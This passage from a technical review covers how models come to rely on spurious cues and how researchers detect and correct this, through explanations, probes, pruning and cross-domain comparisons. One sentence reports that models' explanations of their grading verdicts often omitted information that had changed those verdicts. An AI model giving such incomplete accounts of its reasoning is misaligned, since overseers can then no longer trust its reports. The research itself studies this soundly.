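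More variety in training can even hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Designers therefore have to vary the cue independently of the task, which they can do only for cues they already suspect.

Some remedies change the training method instead of the data. Gerigk and colleagues added a second classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features alone, and trained the visual part of the policy to make the task hard to identify. They report that this often eliminates the shortcut. Yang and colleagues deducted half a point of reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Before this change, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points; afterward, it had no effect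 on the rate, and accuracy on the problems with that line rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Here too, the designers already knew which decision to supervise.

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the misleading inputs instead. They trained one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then compared subsets either by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. The second option needed far fewer questions than a standard method that repeatedly consults the expert. But both options require information that the original recordings don't contain.

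A policy can also keep learning after the change, as the nurses did. *Online State-Representation Adaptation under Synthetic Interaction-Cue Remapping* (Yin, November 2026) simulated a choice between approaching and avoiding a possible threat. A simple statistical model predicted the true state from six cues. After 160 training rounds, some cues reversed, weakened or became pure noise, and a previously weak cue became informative. One copy of the model kept updating whenever it received a label, while another stayed frozen.

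In the last 20 of 100 rounds after the change, the updated copy chose correctly 93.39% of the time and the frozen one 64.63%. The difference of 28.76 percentage points has a 95% interval from 8.73 to 53.19, largely because the six test environments differed so much:

| Cues chosen for reversal | Another change | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 86.39% | 92.43% |
| 0 | One cue became noise | 85.93% | 93.87% |
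| 2 | None | 73.06% | 93.12% |
| 2 | One cue became noise | 89.10% | 95.32% |
| 4 | None | 13.70% | 94.07% |
| 4 | One cue became noise | 39.63% | 91.53% |

Every environment also had one weakened cue and changes in noise, and some had delayed or occasionally wrong labels, so the table does not show the effect of reversals alone. The pattern still fits the earlier calculation, in which a reversed cue did far more damage than a cue that became noise.

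The task was also favourable to updating. The best prediction was always a weighted sum of the cues, which is the kind of rule the model could learn. Labels arrived within two rounds and were at least 95% accurate. Yin also tested a learner that saw only the payoff of its own choice, and it reached 94.23%. But in this task a positive payoff always meant that the choice had been right, so that learner could also work out the correct answer every time.

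## Finding out which cues a model uses

Experimenters who plant a cue know which one to change in the test. Someone who receives a finished model may not know that an unexpected cue exists, and nobody can measure how well a cue will predict the criterion at another hospital until someone identifies it. Measuring the validity of every feature in the data would not be enough, because an unreliable cue does no harm if the model ignores it.

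A cue can be related to the label in the data without affecting the model. The model can also represent a cue in its internal activations, where an analyst can detect it, without using it to produce the answer. To establish that the model uses a cue, an analyst has to show that changing the cue changes the output.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

The most familiar tool for image models is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to a decision. A simple version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Heatmaps are meant to show what affects the output, but each one covers a single picture and cannot mark a cue that is not in it.

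In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user is not looking for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to pictures the model had put in other classes. They called the model "spurious" if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the marked class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class.

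They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, they compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The spurious model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. The normal model did not use the tag, but its heatmaps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

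A user who does not know about the tag may have only pictures without it. On such pictures, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The heatmaps from those three methods did differ, so this result alone is less discouraging than the paper's conclusion. But a user normally has no second model to compare, and the difference would not reveal a tag that appears in neither heatmap.

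Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The experimenters warned one group, chosen at random, about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
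|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as stripes. Only people who had both the warning and these scores rejected the model that relied on a spurious cue. Without a warning, explanations lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some unease but doesn't show that people had found the problem. People who saw influential training pictures were as wary of the normal model as of the one with the spurious cue.

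These explanations can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but they are poor at revealing cues nobody suspected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some of them may detect unknown cues. It too evaluates explanations by comparing models that rely on a misleading cue with models that do not. This comparison is useful for choosing an explanation method but not for inspecting a single model.

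### Editing the input

The most direct way to show that a cue changes the output is to change the cue, leave everything else alone and run the model again. This also requires a named cue, but computers can now suggest candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system for text classifiers that works as follows:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
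2. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often to texts that have the pattern but a different true label.
4. One language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another checks the rewriting. The system then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

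Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established some of the cues they use. The system found ten patterns, including overlapping words and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six.

The pattern that neither classifier used was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present. An analyst looking only at the data would have considered it an obvious shortcut.

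The system also tested 13 patterns in film reviews and found that the classifier used none of them to judge whether a review was positive. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words that express sentiment. Redundancy may also explain the result, since the other words in a rewritten review still convey the same sentiment, and a classifier that relies on all of them would hardly change its answer. A model whose answer stays the same when one cue is edited may therefore still use that cue when its substitutes are missing.

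Edits can also change more than the analyst intended. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. The system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The system cannot find cues that are hard to write as a short program, such as topic or style.

### Searching for features nobody has named

Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Analysts look for candidate cues among these features, naming each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the features may be a weak tool for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones, including spurious correlations in existing predictive models.

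*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this kind of discovery by planting unusual combinations, such as Croatian text with emoticons, in 0.1% to 1% of a collection of 10,000 texts. Sparse features recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts in ten batches generally found each combination at least once, but not reliably. The test shows that sparse features can reveal a cue in the data, but not whether a classifier trained on that data would use it.

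*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in a toy model with five known features, an autoencoder that allowed too few active features mixed correlated features together but kept uncorrelated ones separate. An unexpected cue is often correlated with the expected one, since both predict the same label. A feature that an analyst has named "water bird" could therefore partly represent the water.

Other methods look for cues inside the model that makes the decision. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside an image model are connected and flags those that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment. Its examples are from the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". No one has to label the cues, but someone still has to decide what an unbiased environment is.

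*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and extracts the main directions of change. These directions provably reveal the spurious factor under certain assumptions, which fail if the factor and the task are naturally correlated. In practice, a person inspects the directions and judges whether one is worth removing.

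It helps to know where a correlation came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds appearing on water, from ones that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds. The survey calls both spurious if they are irrelevant to the intended task, but the signature is much more likely to stop predicting water birds when the pictures come from another source.

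### Asking the model

Asking a model what it relied on takes little effort, but in the grading experiments described earlier, models' answers often left out information that had changed their verdicts. A model may also identify a good cue when asked about it but not use it when making a decision.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In one type of test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record and which answer it would choose. They then swapped the sources' records, kept everything else the same and asked again.

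The table gives results for some of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose an answer when that answer's source had the better record instead of the worse one.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
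| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

The questions about the records test whether a model can identify the cue, and the exchange tests whether the cue changes its choice. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source, but its choices did not depend on which source that was. GPT-6 Sol switched its choice every time.

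Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct choice for these scenarios, but switching is sensible. If exactly one source is right, the sources err independently and their records reflect their true reliability, the odds in favour of the better source are

(7/8 × 1/2) : (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 : 1

so it is right 87.5% of the time.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of these differences. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the disagreement, every model in the table was right at least 96% of the time. The models also differed in how much the order of the reports in the text affected them. Changing the order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 44 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2.

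The prompt can change how much a model uses a cue. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Organizing the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect did not exceed 0.6 points with any of these prompts. A measurement of cue utilization therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who rewrites the prompt should repeat the measurement.

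### Encoding and readout

Zhang and colleagues observed only the models' answers. Laubrock also looked at internal activations, and divided the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two steps. The model first turns the cues in a text into activations (encoding), then turns those activations into an answer (readout). A model can fail at either step, and its answers alone do not show which.

To study encoding, Laubrock used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Here the property was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. To study the answers, he measured how strongly each model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text. He scored both with d′, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

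d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. At a d′ of 0 the model is guessing, at a d′ of 1 it ranks the two texts correctly 76% of the time, and at a negative d′ it usually ranks them in the wrong order.

The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored near or below zero. But a classifier given only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chat messages, so the probes had not uncovered any special knowledge. A successful probe shows that the activations still contain information about a property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

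Post-training reduced the answers' sensitivity (d′) by an average of 0.34 across six model families, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. A fall of this size would reduce a model from ordering about 60% of pairs correctly to guessing. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only eight showed a fall with all three versions of the prompt that Laubrock tried.

The backward use of cues in the chats, described earlier, also appears in G, the measure of matching. With 34 text properties as cues, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for most of the post-trained models. Because the properties overlap, this analysis cannot show which ones the models used.

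Judging negated statements gave the opposite result. Laubrock asked the models whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, the versions before post-training. However, when answering, two of these models, Apertus and OLMo 2, scored a d′ of only −0.88 and 0.80. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, Apertus scored 4.54, the maximum possible, and OLMo 2 scored 3.36. Two other base models already judged the statements perfectly.

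Laubrock used activation patching to find where these changes occurred. This method copies activations from one version of a model into another while both process the same prompt, to show which activations affect the output. Halfway through the fine-tuned Apertus model, copying in the base model's activations for a textbook summary had almost no effect on the judgment of authorship. Copying in its activations for the question and answer cue after the summary raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how they used the text when processing the question.

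This was not true in earlier layers of Apertus, where the activations for the text also carried part of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned activations for the statement alone at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed the encoding as well. Some models with copied activations scored higher or lower than both originals, so the copying can have effects of its own.

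Laubrock's training experiment with about 2,000 labelled news texts, described earlier, also included a control with random labels:

| Test texts | d′ after correct news labels | d′ after random news labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

After training, a probe could still identify the authorship of the chats almost as well as before (1.32 compared with 1.42), so checking only the probe would not have revealed the inverted answers. To find out what the answers were based on, Laubrock trained a second probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. These scores also put the chats in the wrong order, as did classifiers trained only on word frequencies in the news. This supports the earlier explanation that the news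 cues had a different validity in the chats. The second probe helped to identify those cues, but Laubrock needed labelled chats to know that they failed there.

### Pruning features that users have not approved

Inspection cannot reveal a cue that is missing from all the available examples. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore propose weakening any feature that users have not seen and approved. Suppose a company sells an animal classifier that recognizes horses partly by a copyright tag. A customer whose pictures have no tags sees that the heatmaps highlight the animals and approves these examples. The method then reduces the model's sensitivity to features absent from them, including the tag.

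It does so by running the approved examples through the network and multiplying the activation of each internal feature by

average squared activation / (average squared activation + λ)

where the average is over the approved examples and λ sets the strength of the pruning. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an average squared activation of 1 keeps 91% of its strength, and one with an average of 0.001 keeps 1%. A single neuron may respond to both horses and tags, so a second version first regroups the activations into principal components, the main patterns in which they vary together. As a rule of thumb, Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean examples by no more than 5%.

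They tested the second version on a classifier of film reviews. They had added "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning raised this to 88.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%. The classifier had relied mainly on the "fine" inside "unrefined", which it processed as a separate piece of text. When they left "unrefined" out of the added sentence, the classifier did not learn to rely on the sentence, which is another example of availability affecting which cues a model uses.

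Pruning was less successful on some images. In photographs of skin lesions, a coloured patch was a cue to one diagnosis. The second version raised accuracy on pictures with an added patch by more than 10 percentage points, but did not eliminate the model's reliance on the patch. Retraining the model on pictures without patches hardly helped. In a mountain bike recognition task, where the misleading cue was a grey frame around the picture, no method improved accuracy on the framed pictures.

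The main objection is that pruning can also discard robust cues, because the multiplier depends on how active a feature was in the approved examples, not on how well it predicts the criterion. If the engineers with the tide model approved only examples from cloudy nights, the method would weaken the model's use of moonlight, however reliable that cue is on clear nights.

Linhardt and colleagues found a drawback of this kind in a classifier that detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They approved 400 examples in which the heatmaps highlighted the hair. Pruning reduced the model's reliance on shirt collars, which had counted as evidence against blond hair, and the model then identified more blond men and more blond people wearing neckties. But it identified fewer blond people in hats or in blurry pictures, because the hair was hard to see and the model needed the weaker cues that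 pruning had removed.

Most of the tests could not have revealed such a drawback because they added the misleading cue to every picture, whatever its class. The cue therefore gave no information about the class, so ignoring it could only help. Measuring accuracy on the approved examples would not reveal the drawback either, since the cue does not appear in them. A fair test of pruning would include both cases where the cue predicts the class correctly and cases where it does not.

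Weakening a known cue can have a similar drawback. Ravuru and Srivastava corrected a toxicity classifier for the patterns their system had found, most of which were mentions of social groups. They compared it with a classifier corrected for a list of insults. With one correction method, the first classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups in the test but less accurate on toxic comments about each group.

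Linhardt and colleagues suggest continuing to compare the original and pruned models after deployment. When the two disagree, the original model's answer depends on features that nobody approved. If the true outcomes of those cases become available, they would show whether those features improved the original model's answers.

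## Comparisons of models across many real environments

An experiment with a planted cue can show that training makes a model rely on a bad cue, but the experimenters decide how well the cue predicts and how badly it fails. When a model is used at another hospital or in a later year, many cues change at once, by amounts no experimenter chose. Researchers have compared thousands of models across such natural changes. These comparisons are better evidence of whether using every cue that predicts well usually helps, but they rarely show which cue caused a particular drop in performance.

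Most of these researchers call an environment a domain. In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on new cases from the environments that supplied its training data. Out-of-domain accuracy is its accuracy in an environment that supplied none. The difference between them is the shift gap:

shift gap = out-of-domain accuracy − in-domain accuracy

A model that is 88% accurate in-domain and 83% accurate out-of-domain has a shift gap of −5 percentage points. A gap near zero does not by itself show that a model is good. A model that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone has no gap if diabetes is equally common in both domains, because its accuracy equals the share of people without the disease.

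### Causal features against all features

The worst-case guarantee described earlier suggests that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should cope better with a new environment. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks. The data were tables about people, and the outcomes included income, voting, hospital readmission and whether a student would answer a question correctly. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task into groups. One task was to predict whether a person had a diagnosis of diabetes, with domains defined by race:

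| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | 4: education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | The causal features, plus others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if it may also affect them | 17, including obesity, diet, alcohol and exercise |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | 6, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance |
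| All | Everything in the table | 25 |

Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treating diabetes gives people a reason to get insured.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They used ensembles of decision trees, several neural networks designed for tabular data, methods meant to make models robust to new domains, and causal methods such as invariant risk minimization. They tuned every method on in-domain data only.

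In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margins of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with all the features also had a significantly smaller shift gap than models with only the causal features. The causal model had the smaller gap only for hospital mortality, because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with only the causal features did essentially the same in seven of the 16 tasks, which means that many of them had learned very little. The results also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight.

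Nastl and Hardt identified anti-causal features in five tasks. On their own, these features predicted no better in-domain than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. This is a reason not to judge an unexpected cue only by how well it predicts on its own, since it can still be useful in combination with others.

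Causal methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, they never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied the search for invariant cues by Peters and colleagues, described earlier, to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

### How far the result supports using every cue

Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for using every cue that predicts well, whether or not anyone can explain it. Nastl and Hardt conclude that, for data like theirs, people might as well train the best possible model on all available features. They put the burden on supporters of causal techniques to find real datasets where those techniques succeed.

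Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. They think the assumptions behind its worst-case guarantee are unlikely to hold in their data. For example, a cause may not have the same effect everywhere, and they cite findings that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. In their simulations, causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy only when the shift was strong.

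They also suggest why ordinary training might do so well. Suppose a new domain contains the same kinds of people as the old one, in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome as before. The best prediction for each kind is then unchanged, so a model that has learned these predictions well gains nothing by discarding features. This is the stability condition from the earlier section, applied to all the features together.

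The comparison is less informative about any single cue. In the diabetes task, the full set has 21 more features than the causal set, so useful features could hide a harmful one. Two other tests by Nastl and Hardt reduce this worry. They added single features to the arguably causal set, which gave similar or better out-of-domain accuracy. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and only a few, all in the task about students' answers, did significantly better than the full set. Those few all omitted the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the harmful feature here was a causal one.

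The features are also not very surprising, because somebody chose to record every column in these tables. A photograph, by contrast, contains marks and backgrounds that were not deliberately included. The results are therefore better evidence about non-causal cues than about unanticipated ones.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods restricted to invariant features often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. Researchers usually cannot tell from the available domains which features are invariant, and even the right ones may predict poorly in a particular new domain.

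Kostin and colleagues then ask when causal knowledge is worth having if the designers also have a few labelled cases from the new domain. In their example, a model of skin cancer can use only the causes of the disease, or it can add a symptom that may or may not have shifted. The labelled cases can settle the choice only if the two models differ enough in error. For linear regression, with plenty of data from the old domain, the necessary difference is roughly proportional to

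log(number of candidate models) / number of labelled cases

If the difference in error is a tenth as large, the designers need about ten times as many labelled cases, though with ordinary cross-validation they may need a hundred times as many. When the difference is too small for the number of labelled cases they have, no algorithm can reliably match the better model's accuracy. Causal knowledge helps most when shifts are large, because large shifts produce large differences in error. This fits Nastl and Hardt's simulations and suggests that the shifts in their real datasets were mostly too mild for causal features to give an advantage.

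*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction from an outcome's Markov boundary, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these features, no others add any information about the outcome. In 3,450 simulated tasks, giving models only the true boundary reduced the median error by between 2% and 35%, depending on the type of model. But when algorithms had to estimate the boundary from data, models using the estimated sets rarely did better than models using every feature, and leaving out a feature that belonged was more harmful than including one that did not. The training and test data had the same distribution, so the study did not test how models perform under shifts. The results suggest that a designer who removes features based on imperfect causal knowledge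 is likely to lose accuracy even when the distribution stays the same.

### Accuracy on the line

Results from images agree with those from the tables. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's out-of-domain accuracy against its in-domain accuracy, stretching both scales to spread out accuracies near 0% or 100%. In many cases the points fell close to a rising straight line. For satellite images, with test pictures taken several years after the training pictures, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a later replication of its test set, the line accounted for 99.6%.

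The models usually lost accuracy in the new domain, but those that were more accurate in the training domain were generally more accurate in the new one too. One exception was tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many people took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious cues are rare in practice. If a cue raises accuracy in training and lowers it elsewhere, models that rely on it more should do better in training and worse elsewhere, so the line relating the two accuracies should slope down.

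The worked example from the earlier section shows when this reasoning is right. Suppose several policies give the expected cue its usual weight of 0.5 but differ in their weight on the unexpected one:

| Weight on the unexpected cue | Achievement in training | Achievement if its validity falls to 0.3 | Achievement if its validity falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
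| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

If the cue collapses, the order of the policies reverses, but if it loses only half its validity, both policies that use it still do better than the one that does not. A rising line is therefore decent evidence against a collapse if the models rely on the cue to different degrees.

But suppose all the policies give the cue a weight of 0.6 and differ only in how much random noise they add to their outputs. A collapse then reduces every policy's achievement by the same proportion, about 59%. The policy that did best in training still does best afterwards, and the line still rises, although every policy would have done better without the cue.

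The line can slope upward even when a spurious cue is present. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by training more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had planted the region of the world as a misleading cue to the label. When the training labels were correct, models that did better in training also did better on the test images, which lacked the planted cue. The slope turned negative only when the researchers added random errors to the training labels and the models memorized them.

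### When the new environment keeps the old cue

A test in a new environment cannot expose reliance on a cue that still works there. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are misspecified. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) explains that this means models using all the correlations in the training data still do well in the new domain.

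This is a good objection to using such datasets to compare remedies for spurious cues, but a weaker one to using them to estimate how often cues fail. If the new domains resemble the places where people will use the model, a rising line is good news about those places. They may not, since the makers of these benchmarks mostly did not draw the domains at random.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked out-of-distribution tests against shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified. They studied ten models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. The known shortcuts included choosing words close to those in the question, and choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who". To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, they compared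 its accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut can solve with its accuracy on those that it cannot.

They ranked the models by reliance on five shortcuts, then ranked them again by accuracy on each of five other datasets. The agreement between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcuts |
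|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

With only ten models, the small differences near the top mean little. The low figures for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are more striking because an ordinary in-domain test did much better. Even a dataset with good overall agreement can mislead someone who only wants to pick the best model. T5-Large scored highest on NewsQA, but its accuracy dropped by 4.65% on average when the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on them.

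One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. A model that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A model that uses these shortcuts may gain accuracy on a new dataset that shares them. The shortcuts are robust cues if the goal is only to score well on these datasets, but they become spurious when users ask questions that the shortcuts cannot solve. TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training but the best for exposing shortcuts, so a dataset that shares a shortcut is not necessarily a bad test.

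### Searching for the cases where better models do worse

A domain can also contain some cases where a cue still works and others where it fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to look for groups of cases on which the line slopes down. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-domain accuracy.
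2. Run every model on every case from the new domain and record whether it was right.
3. Choose how many cases to select, and give each case an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between the models' in-domain accuracy and their accuracy on the selected cases as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen number.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

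In one dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras, models trained on pictures from three locations and classified 6,122 pictures from a fourth. The correlation between the models' in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 0.89 on all the pictures but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. The subset left out pictures that looked like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, and included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures taken at night.

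In another dataset, models trained on chest X-rays from four sources, then judged whether 71,433 X-rays from a fifth showed any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the images. The researchers' detailed results instead list −0.46 for a subset of that size, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.

### Whether the search would find such cases anyway

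One objection is that anyone who searches for bad cases will find some. Suppose model A is right on 900 of 1,000 images and model B on 800. Both are right on 700, only A is right on 200, and only B is right on 100. If we drop the 200 images that only A gets right, B is right on all of the remaining 800 and A on only 87.5% of them. The ranking reverses on this subset, which contains 80% of the images, although B beat A on only 100.

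This example shows that the size of a subset exaggerates the problem, because cases that every model gets right can make the subset larger without affecting the direction of the correlation. Better models therefore do not do worse on all of the 55,000 X-rays.

However, choosing cases this way works for two models because their errors are already known. If models made errors independently, a subset chosen because one group of good models did badly on it would not be unusually hard for another group of good models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected cases using one group of models and reported correlations for a separate group, so the reversals reflect errors that good models share. The reversal in the X-rays was weaker, but still present, when the two groups came from different families of network designs.

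For comparison, random subsets of 1,000 camera pictures had a correlation of 0.89, the same as the full set, so taking a smaller sample does not produce the reversal.

The comparison with the images that models most often got wrong is less clear. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations near zero for these images and conclude that difficulty does not explain their results. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays the correlation is exactly zero, probably because almost no model got any of them right, so accuracy barely varied between models. For the hardest 7,500 it is −0.44. The comparison is more convincing at larger sizes, with a correlation of 0.80 for the hardest 50,000 X-rays and −0.83 for the selected 50,000.

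Mislabelled images could also contribute to the reversal. A better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as an error when the label is wrong. Using separate models for the final test would not remove this effect, because all good models would share it. Some evidence against this explanation comes from general vision-language models, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested without special training on these tasks. Among those models, higher in-domain accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected images, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. If labelling errors caused the reversal, they should have hurt the better vision-language models too. But these models may have seen the public datasets before, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

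The amount that the search found varied a lot between datasets. The table shows the largest subset in each that met the researchers' threshold of about −0.3. A rank correlation is less sensitive to a few unusual models than an ordinary one:

| New domain | Cases | Largest subset | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
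| Tissue slides, one hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camera pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The search found almost nothing in the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive even for the 250 selected. This counts against the objection that a search always succeeds. The rank correlations also cast doubt on the reversals for the 60,000 tissue slides, one of the larger subsets, and for the 1,000 camera pictures, where the rank correlation is only −0.22. The reversals for the online comments and the X-rays hold up well on both measures.

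Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say in their preprint that the rising line "is often" an artifact of pooling different cases. In the published abstract, they say it "can be", which is closer to what the table supports.

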